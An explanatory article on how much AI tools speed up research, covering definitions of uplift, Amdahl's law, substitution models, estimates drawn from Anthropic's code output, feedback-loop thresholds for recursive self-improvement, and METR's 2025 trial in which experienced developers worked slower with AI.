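# How much AI tools speed up research, and how far people limit the gain

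## What research uplift is and where people may limit it

Research uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a researcher or research organisation achieves. An uplift of 1 means no change, and an uplift of 2 means twice as much. Uplift became a pressing question once AI tools began to do parts of the work themselves. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this change inside the company. At first, staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. From 2025, agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) wrote and edited whole files. Now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

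AI tools now make some research tasks many times faster. It is harder to say how much they increase total research output, because they speed up some steps of a project far more than others. Research on AI itself attracts the most attention, since faster AI research may produce better AI, which may speed up the research again.

### One project, stage by stage

A researcher at an AI company might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same texts if it were trained on the easy ones first. She may have thirty ideas like this but only enough computing power to test three, so the project can't start until she, and probably her manager, have chosen which ones to test.

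The next step is to write a program that scores each text for difficulty, another that sorts the texts, changes to the training software, and tests. An agent can write most of this code from a short description. Anthropic says that people there still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

To run the experiment, she trains one model on sorted texts and another on shuffled texts, several times each, to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. She then has to wait for computers, because her colleagues also want the limited research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than for training the final model. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. In their experience, small experiments mainly take coding time, so faster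 coding helps those most. But she sometimes has to run larger experiments, because some techniques that fail on small models work on large ones.

Suppose the model trained on sorted texts performs 1% better. An agent can draw the charts, compute the statistics and draft a summary in minutes, but the researcher has to decide whether she thinks the improvement is real. She then has to decide whether to repeat the experiment on a larger model, try a variant or drop the idea.

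| Stage | What AI tools can do | What holds the stage up |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Search earlier work, suggest ideas | People |
| Writing the code | Most of it | Little, apart from human review |
| Running experiments | Launch, watch and restart runs | Computers |
| Reading the results | Charts, statistics, a first summary | People |
| Deciding what to do next | Propose options | People |

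OpenAI describes a similar division of work. Agents there contributed to implementation and experiments through August 2026 but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that people still set the research goals, choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

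### Four measures of the gain

Say that the researcher works forty hours a week and that, before AI, she spent twenty of them coding. With an agent the same code takes her two and a half hours. The task speed-up is the time a given task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, here 8. (It can also fall below 1. In a trial that the non-profit evaluator METR (2025) ran on early-2025 tools, software tasks took 19% longer with AI.)

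Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the total value of a person's work, including the effect of any change in which tasks they choose. Suppose the researcher has time to spare and asks an agent for an interactive dashboard of her training runs. Building it by hand would have taken her two weeks, and the agent takes half an hour, a task speed-up of 160. But she would never have spent two weeks on a dashboard, so it must be worth much less to the project than two weeks of her work. METR (2026) used a similar example to explain to survey readers why speed overstates value. METR staff call such work "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began using an agent to build, in minutes, personal apps that would once have taken months. He had written almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. The research institute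 Epoch AI also treats its estimates of time saved as an upper bound, because without AI engineers would have built less or built something different.

A note on task substitution by METR (2026) quantifies the gap with an example. An engineer divides an eight-hour day between documents, which take one hour each, and changes to shared code, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so neither is worth anything without the other. The engineer still gets the most value by spending half the day on each. Making code changes 5 times faster therefore multiplies the value of the day by 2.24.

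The same example shows why it is ambiguous to say only that AI makes work "faster". The work the engineer now does in a day with AI would have taken 3 times as long without it, but AI makes the work they used to do in a day only 1.67 times faster. Value uplift lies between these two figures. It is smaller than the speed-up on the work people choose once they have AI, but it can exceed the speed-up on the work they did before.

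Researcher uplift is value uplift for a researcher, meaning the rise in effective research labour per person. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, defines an uplift of X as being as useful as having all researchers work X times faster at everything they do. Researcher uplift can be smaller than the rise in the value of a researcher's work to her employer. If she also uses the agent to clear old bugs and build a tool for the sales team, the company gains, but she doesn't learn about easy and hard texts any sooner. The two figures are the same for someone who does only research.

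The overall research speed-up is how many times faster an organisation's research progresses, and it depends on computing power as well as labour. Suppose one round of a project takes five days of a researcher's work and then five days of machine time. A researcher uplift of 2 cuts her part to two and a half days, so the round takes seven and a half days instead of ten, which is 1.33 times faster. She can start something else while she waits, but then she needs more of the same machines. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the overall speed-up equals the gain in labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by the gain in compute to the power 0.45. The exponents are one person's estimate, but with compute unchanged they imply that a researcher uplift of 2 gives an overall speed-up of 1.46, and that doubling the pace of research would take a researcher uplift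 of about 3.5.

### Amdahl's law

If the researcher does the same mix of work as before, her twenty hours of coding shrink to two and a half and the other twenty hours stay the same, so the week's work now takes 22.5 hours. That is 0.5 + 0.5/8 of the old week, so her work is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78 times faster overall. Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the other twenty hours would remain, so the overall speedup could never exceed 2.

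Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If work that takes a share p of the total time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s is, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p). This limit rises steeply as p approaches 1, from 5 when AI speeds up work that took 80% of the time to 20 when that share is 95%.

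The slow part is a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall speed because speeding up the other steps no longer helps much. In the example, making the agent twice as fast again, so that coding goes 16 times faster, raises the total speedup only from 1.78 to 1.88. Making the other half of the week just 1.3 times faster raises it to 2.24. Bottlenecks also move. Coding took up half of the old week but takes up 11% of the new one. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code that human review has already become a bottleneck.

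The arithmetic is based on a fixed mix of tasks. Economists also model people who shift their time towards the tasks AI has sped up, and in most of these models the gain can exceed 2. Kwa finds that the gain is again capped at 2 if non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, meaning that no amount of extra code can make up for a shortage of non-coding work.

### Judgement, checking and understanding

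Three different human activities fill the half of the week that is not coding, and each could limit the gain in its own way.

Judgement, which researchers often call taste, is deciding what to try. In *Does AI speed up research?*, a blog post by two research assistants on empirical research in general, Iyer goes through the work from first idea to publication and concludes that AI helps least with taste, so taste sets the limit for the rest. This is opinion, though it comes from people whose own tasks agents are taking over. Anthropic similarly says that people are still better, for now, at picking the important problems, telling trustworthy results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to give up on an approach.

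Checking is finding out whether a result is right. How much human time it takes depends on the task. A well-specified task is one whose result a program or a clear rule can grade, such as making code run faster while it still passes its tests. Checking the result of such a task takes almost no human time. No program or clear rule can grade the claim that easy texts should come first. The sorting program may have dropped some of the hardest texts by mistake, and the 1% may come from that, but somebody has to think of this possibility before anyone can look for it.

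Understanding is knowing why a result holds and what follows from it. Even if the 1% survives every check, it may have nothing to do with difficulty. Easy texts tend to be short, so sorting by difficulty also puts texts of similar length together, and the computers then process less of the blank filler that evens out lengths. If that is the cause, sorting by length would do just as well, and a year of work on better difficulty scores would be wasted. A researcher who had only checked the number would not know this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) treats reduced human attention to the work as a risk regardless of any effect on speed.

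Some of these limits exist because AI cannot yet do the work well, and others exist because people choose to do it themselves. For example, OpenAI's staff could in principle let an agent decide when to deploy a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon et al., 2026) proposes separate measures for the extent of automation, the rate of AI progress and human oversight. These are useful because a company might speed up by checking less, and a measure of speed alone would show that as a pure gain.

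### Why the size of uplift matters for forecasts

AI research differs from most other research in that its product is also one of its tools. This creates a feedback loop in which a better model helps researchers find better training methods, and those methods yield a better model. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person would be able to design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now often speak of recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) found the term too loose for technical use, since some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous growth.

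When better AI speeds up AI research, the resulting improvements can shrink with each round. If a 10% improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further 5%, and that to a further 2.5%, the total gain levels off at 20%. If the 10% instead leads to 12%, and the 12% to 14.4%, progress accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this difference with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. Rapid progress doesn't prove that it is above 1, because progress can have other sources, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

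In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much uplift would make AI progress speed up by itself, with no growth in human labour or training compute. They measure models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On their rough figures, progress would speed up by itself if each additional point on the index raised effective research effort by at least 15%. Their estimate for the recent past is 9%, but it relies on a survey of Anthropic staff that they consider too optimistic. They also think the figure has been rising. The estimate is close enough to the threshold that an error in measured uplift could change the forecast.

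Expectations differ sharply on whether people will continue to limit the speed of research. On one view they will, because each gain in coding leaves judgement and checking as a larger share of the work, and an organisation that produces ten times as many results has ten times as many to assess. Producing more code also does not help researchers choose which questions to ask. AI may not become good at choosing questions through training on more data with more computing power. Anthropic lists this among the ways progress could stall, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

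The opposite view is that the human steps matter less than they seem to. Anthropic argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Even if AI never acquired research taste, a researcher who spent all her time setting direction could steer far more work than before. AI systems may also learn taste, as they have learned other skills they once lacked, and then the twenty hours held fixed under Amdahl's law would start to shrink too.

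Computing power would still limit research even if AI supplied far more thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far additional thinking can replace research compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its findings as inconclusive. Forethought asked the five researchers it interviewed to suppose that 30 digital copies replaced every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. Most still expected the running time of experiments to be the main constraint, and they guessed, with much hesitation, that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

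## Economic models of a researcher helped by AI

Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps the same mix of work after she starts using AI. But once she codes 8 times faster, she may prefer a different mix, such as testing five variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Her gain from changing the mix depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as code, makes up for less of another, such as judgement.

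### From fixed proportions to flexible ones

At an elasticity of zero, extra code is worth nothing without a matching amount of other work. The researcher then does best to cut her coding from 20 hours a week to 4.4 and spend the other 35.6 on choosing, checking and interpreting. She gets 1.78 times as much of both done, which is the figure Amdahl's law gives.

Economists often start instead from the Cobb-Douglas function, which sets the elasticity at 1:

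Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code and N is the amount of other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, here 0.5. Doubling the code multiplies output by 2^0.5, or 1.41, however much code the researcher already has, so each further gain of 41% takes twice as much extra code as the one before. Under this formula, she still gets the most output by spending half her time coding. She then produces 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, which multiplies her output by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

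The constant-elasticity function, usually shortened to CES, allows any elasticity:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and ρ is the same information in a form that suits the formula. If she divides her time so as to get the most research done, her uplift U depends only on β, σ and g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

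With σ = 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the overall speedup approaches g^β, the Cobb-Douglas result. With σ = 2 and half her time spent on coding, the overall speedup is the average of 8 and 1, or 4.5.

| Elasticity | Hours spent coding | Code, as a multiple of before | Other work, as a multiple of before | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
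| 1 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 0.22 | 4.5 |

At an elasticity of 2, she has almost stopped choosing and checking, and the volume of code makes up for it. That might suit a search through thousands of settings that a program can grade. It suits the project on easy and hard texts much less, because she can't learn from more code whether the 1% improvement comes from difficulty or from length.

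The elasticity also determines whether her uplift has a limit. If coding took no time, her uplift could reach at most 2 at an elasticity of 0 and at most 4 at 0.5, but it would have no limit at 1 or above. So in these models, people cap the speed of research only if the elasticity is below 1 and AI doesn't learn to do the rest of the work.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes an elasticity below 1 throughout. He models research in any field as a large set of tasks, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine only when the machine gets more of it done per dollar than a person would. If a tenth of the laboratory's budget goes to machines, making them 1% better at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by 0.1%. As they improve further, the laboratory spends less on those tasks, so the machines' share of the budget shrinks and each improvement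 adds less than the last. The share grows again when machines take over new tasks. On this model, if agents only get better at coding, each improvement will speed up research by less than the one before.

### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research. Kwa found a way to estimate uplift without knowing the elasticity, starting from a figure that Anthropic published. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged (added to the company's shared codebase) 8 times as many lines of code per person per day as they did before agents could run code. The company gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024, when output per person was flat. Anthropic says the 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

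This 8 is a different quantity from the one in the example above. There, AI made each hour of coding 8 times as productive. Anthropic counted total code, which also depends on how many hours people now spend coding. If M is the factor by which total code rose, the CES model implies

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Kwa sets M at 8 and β at 0.5, which is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI helps only with code. Each elasticity then implies a coding speed, a share of time spent coding and an uplift.

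| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so total code can rise eightfold only if coding becomes extremely fast. That speed frees nearly all the old coding hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, and a modest gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The hours researchers choose to spend on coding show how much they value additional code, which can't be inferred from coding speed alone.

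Some of this stability is luck, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.39), the value of M at which σ has no effect on the estimate near an elasticity of 1. If Anthropic had reported 20 times as much code instead of 8, the same formulas would give an uplift from 3.4 to 6.0 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The method will become less precise if code output keeps growing.

The eightfold increase in code also conflicts with a strict human bottleneck, an elasticity of zero, where code is useful only in proportion to other work. Other work took half the week, so it can at most double, and sensible researchers would at most double their code to match. Kwa argues that the elasticity is at least 0.5. At a lower elasticity, coding would have to be more than 23 times faster per hour, and Anthropic's staff would spend less than 17% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Records of how staff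 spend their hours would help to check this. If coding takes about the same share of time as before AI, the elasticity is close to 1.

All of this assumes that people divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Someone who is sure that code can't substitute for judgement could accept the same figure and conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much code.

### How much of the new code counts

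Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, below the simple model's 2.83. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than code on which an expensive training run depends. He therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. For example, if AI made low-stakes coding 8 times faster, it would make high-stakes coding only twice as fast. If low-stakes code took 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

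The new code may also be wordier. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they could not (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a real increase of 4.4 times, and Kwa's model then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 and then 8 times in the next two quarters, and in his experience the newer models are not much wordier than the ones before them. But he concedes that researchers who move very fast may stop reading their code, which could let it bloat.

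Some of the code does something new but of little value. METR staff have generated a chart of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redone a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The CES model accounts for some of this, since extra code loses value quickly when the elasticity of substitution is low, but not for people who code because they enjoy it. Kwa thinks writing code has become more fun, and people may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, though they may still care about a number the company tracks and publishes.

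Nate Rush, a colleague whose objection Kwa includes in the note, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold than to 8-fold. The Cobb-Douglas estimate then falls to about 1.6. The argument against a tight human bottleneck also becomes much weaker, because with a 2.5-fold increase, even an elasticity of 0.2 requires coding to be only about 7.5 times faster per hour, which is well within what Kwa considers possible.

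The research gain also depends on who writes the code. Anthropic sells products, and code that improves a product can earn money without advancing research. Kwa accepts that the gain would be smaller if the extra code came mostly from people outside research. He worries less about changes in who counts as a contributor, because if sales staff, for example, had started to write a little code, they would have lowered the average.

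Kwa assumes that AI doesn't help with reading, writing or analysis, which makes his estimate too low. If AI made that half of the work just 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. An uplift of 2.5 is thus a reasonable reading of Anthropic's count, but it depends heavily on how much of the new code is useful. Rush's discounts, which are no more extreme than Kwa's own figures for wordiness, bring the estimate below 2.

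### Why speed overstates value

The task speed-up also overstates the gain from barely useful code, as it does for the dashboard that the researcher would never have built without AI. Suppose a simpler dashboard would take her 20 hours by hand and takes one hour with an agent, but she would give up only two hours of her core work to have it. The task speed-up is 20, but the hour she spends on the dashboard is only twice as valuable to her as an hour of core work.

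If she spends the other 39 hours of the week exactly as she did before AI, the week's work would have taken her 59 hours without it, so AI made her 1.48 times faster. But the week is worth only as much as 41 hours of core work, a value uplift of 1.03. METR makes a similar calculation for an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by speed, the academic is 3.9 times as productive.

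Value uplift lies between the speed-ups on the old and new mixes of work, as in METR's example of documents and code changes, because of how people choose their tasks. With AI, the researcher can do her old mix in less time and use the time saved to do more of it, so her gain in value is at least as large as her speed-up on that mix. Before AI, she could have done the new mix on a smaller scale but chose something else, so her gain in value can't be larger than her speed-up on the new mix.

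In the Cobb-Douglas example, the value uplift is 2.83, between limits of 1.78 and 4.5. The upper limit is 4.5 because the work the researcher now does in a 40-hour week would take 180 hours without AI, with 160 hours spent on code and 20 on other work. Asking her how long her current work would take without AI therefore gives a speedup of 4.5, which is larger than the value uplift. METR's survey of technical workers likewise found larger gains in speed than in value.

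Cunningham and Whitfill prove that the upper limit can be far too high, since the time saved on tasks people never did before AI can overstate the gain in value by any factor. Both limits also depend on people choosing their tasks well. If people misjudge where AI helps, or spend time learning tools that will help them later, the true gain can fall outside the limits.

Estimates for the wider economy have the same problem. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. They concluded that it raises productivity by about 17%. METR objects that the tasks people give Claude may differ from the work they used to do in the same category. Someone whose job includes writing memos may now ask for many quick memos that nobody would have written by hand, and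 a fivefold speed-up on those doesn't mean that the memos they already wrote get done five times faster.

### Adding research compute

Kwa's figure leaves out research compute. Greenblatt's rule includes it by applying the Cobb-Douglas formula again, this time to labour and compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. With no extra compute, 2.83 times the labour gives 1.77 times the progress, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives 1.66. This may be why Kwa puts researcher uplift above 2 while Anthropic puts the acceleration due to AI well below 2. Growth in compute can speed up a company's research much further. Kwa notes that compute triples every year, which alone multiplies progress by about 1.6. If compute grew 8 times while researcher uplift reached 3.52, research would go 5.1 times faster, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of 2.

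The exponents are open to question. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, under a Cobb-Douglas formula, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget between the inputs in proportion to their exponents. An exponent of 0.55 on labour would mean that a little over half of research spending goes on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. This is a loose check, because that cost is not the whole research budget, but an exponent of one third would turn 2.83 times the labour into only 1.41 times the progress.

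The rule also assumes an elasticity of 1 between people and computers. If researchers could replace experiments with careful thought only half as easily, at an elasticity of 0.5, the same labour would give 1.55 times the progress, and no amount of extra labour could raise that above 2.2 times. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure this elasticity by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

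### Limits to parallel work

Kwa defines uplift as equivalent to having every researcher work faster. Agents often help instead by adding workers who all start at the same time. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this kind of help has limits that standard models leave out.

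A second research team that does the same work as the first adds no new ideas, whereas a second factory doubles the output of goods. Standard growth models allow for some of this duplication, but they still assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred million. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and each round depends on the one before.

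In his model, useful research effort equals the smaller of two quantities: the supply of researchers and equipment, and the capacity to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He calls this capacity parallelization technology. In AI research, one limit on it is that each step of a training run has to wait for the previous step. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips would shorten each run. Another limit is that agents need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results.

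Copies of an AI system may be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, records and context at once. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast the capacity for parallel work improves. If it keeps pace with the supply of researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it lags behind that supply but improves faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates without limit, but later. If it improves more slowly than that technology, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

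This argument does not depend on human judgement, so the limits would remain even if AI took over every human step. But the argument is theoretical, and Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to organise them. He proposes an experiment in which increasingly large groups of agents have a fixed time to make the training of a small language model more efficient. It would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

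### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues derive their threshold, a 15% gain in research effort per index point, from three quantities. AI progress speeds up by itself when their product exceeds 1:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency means how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Among past models, capability has risen by about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index each time compute grew 2.7-fold, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. Each index point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

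Their estimate of 9% for the recent past comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence for any uplift was inconclusive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than tenfold. Kwa's figure of 2.83 gives less than 7% a point. Greenblatt's rule, which also counts the compute that didn't grow, lowers that to under 4%, which is closer to the quantity the formula uses.

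The loop appears to fall well short of the threshold on these figures, but the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of 10 times. If the higher estimate were right and research effort still tripled, the return to research would double and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so an actual gain of 9% a point would be enough. In a METR note about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

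An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model takes two computing steps, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. As that step comes to need less computing, the other makes up nearly all of the total, so further improvement to the first hardly matters. This is Amdahl's law applied to the algorithms. Agents will probably help most where a program can check the result, such as making existing code run faster, but some of that work can yield only limited gains. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

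Better algorithms may also need larger models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case they work through, progress stops once algorithms need more training compute than is available, however good the automated researchers are. AI could also become much better at research tasks that are easy to grade without improving as much at other work. Algorithms would then improve ever faster while the effect on the economy stayed modest.

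The calibration leaves out money, which could strengthen the loop. More capable models bring in more revenue, which AI companies can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within individual companies, but they have not yet estimated how much it adds.

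## Controlled experiments on the speed of work with AI

The economic models start from an estimate of how much AI speeds up a piece of work, which controlled experiments try to measure. Researchers randomly assign which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it. If people chose for themselves, they would use AI where they expected it to help most, and researchers could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of that choice.

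Early experiments on programmers found large gains. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite speedups of 21% and 56% on coding tasks but doubt that such results carry over to ordinary work. The 56% comes from an experiment in which people wrote a very basic web server, a short exercise that probably resembles much of AI models' training data. Other studies followed programmers in their normal jobs and found that output rose by 14% to 51%. They measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or finished contributions, which can all rise when people write longer code or split one change into several.

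### The trial of early-2025 tools

To avoid both problems, Becker and colleagues at METR timed real tasks that developers had defined in advance. The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. The tasks were general software work, not research, and the developers knew their code extremely well.

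Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, a developer who wrote twice as many lines of code with AI would still have finished only one task.

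On 136 tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other 110 tasks, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any corrections they made after another developer reviewed the work. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

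Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a task speed-up of 0.84. The raw averages differ by 34%, but by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' estimates of how long each task would take without AI. Both short and long tasks took longer with AI.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24% on average, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, even though the researchers described the trial to them in detail and offered them money for accurate predictions. The 34 experts in economics predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 in machine learning predicted 38%.

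A developer who believed that AI cut task time by 20% would have thought an hour's work with AI replaced 75 minutes without it. By the measured average, it replaced about 50. The developers were still fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between a task's forecast and actual length was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be a perfect match. One likely reason they misjudged AI's effect is that they did each task only once, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

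The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled developers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds, and had 84 hours to compare after removing unreliable recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for the model and reading its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the hours seem shorter.

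### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

One of the five is overconfidence. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had known when it would help, being allowed to use it should have slowed them very little. Because they expected it to save time, they also used it on tasks where it slowed them down.

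The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, a little over half of the extra time, so review and cleanup alone can't account for the slowdown.

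The remaining three explanations concern the projects and the developers' knowledge of them. The developers reported that AI worked worse in large, complex codebases. It also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which unusual piece of code is there for a reason. Developers lost more time on the tasks they were most familiar with. Someone who already knows which line to change can often change it faster than they can explain the problem to a model and check its answer.

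A developer new to the code would have had less of this knowledge to lose by handing the work to AI. Becker and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with large speedups on new, small projects or in unfamiliar code. This suggests that AI may save researchers more time on methods they have never used than on software they have maintained for years. That is a guess, because the trial included no research tasks or beginners.

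The evidence counts against several technical objections. Developers who used a comparable editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, which suggests that having to use an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the slowdown. The researchers found 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings, and developers used AI in 83.6% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Other ways of measuring the time and calculating the effect gave similar results, and most developers used what were then the leading models.

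Poor use of AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The developers also had the models generate little text on each task. Generating more, for example by running a model several times and picking the best answer, might have made the models more reliable.

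The developers may also have done more than each task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour they had forecast. The larger figure of 1.83 times as much code, which Kwa used to correct Anthropic's count, comes from ten of the developers. If the extra code was useful, the comparison would understate how much AI helped. But if extra work explained the slowdown, developers who reported that their tasks had grown should have slowed down more than the others, and they slowed down less.

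With so few developers, comparing subgroups can only suggest causes, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative. The main result is stronger, although the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero.

The interval also describes uncertainty within one trial, not how much the result might change with other developers and projects. The forum post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the latter by assuming that the effect of AI varies between populations as much as effects in medical and economic trials do. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could find anything from a 55% fall in time to a 193% rise, even with no improvement in AI, and the chance that AI slows developers down on average is only 66% to 79%. The range is this wide because of the assumption, since nobody had yet repeated the trial on enough groups of programmers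 to know how much the effect varies. But the estimate is still a good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a general fact about AI in early 2025.

The trial does show that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. This is a reason for caution about all evidence based on people's estimates of their own gains.

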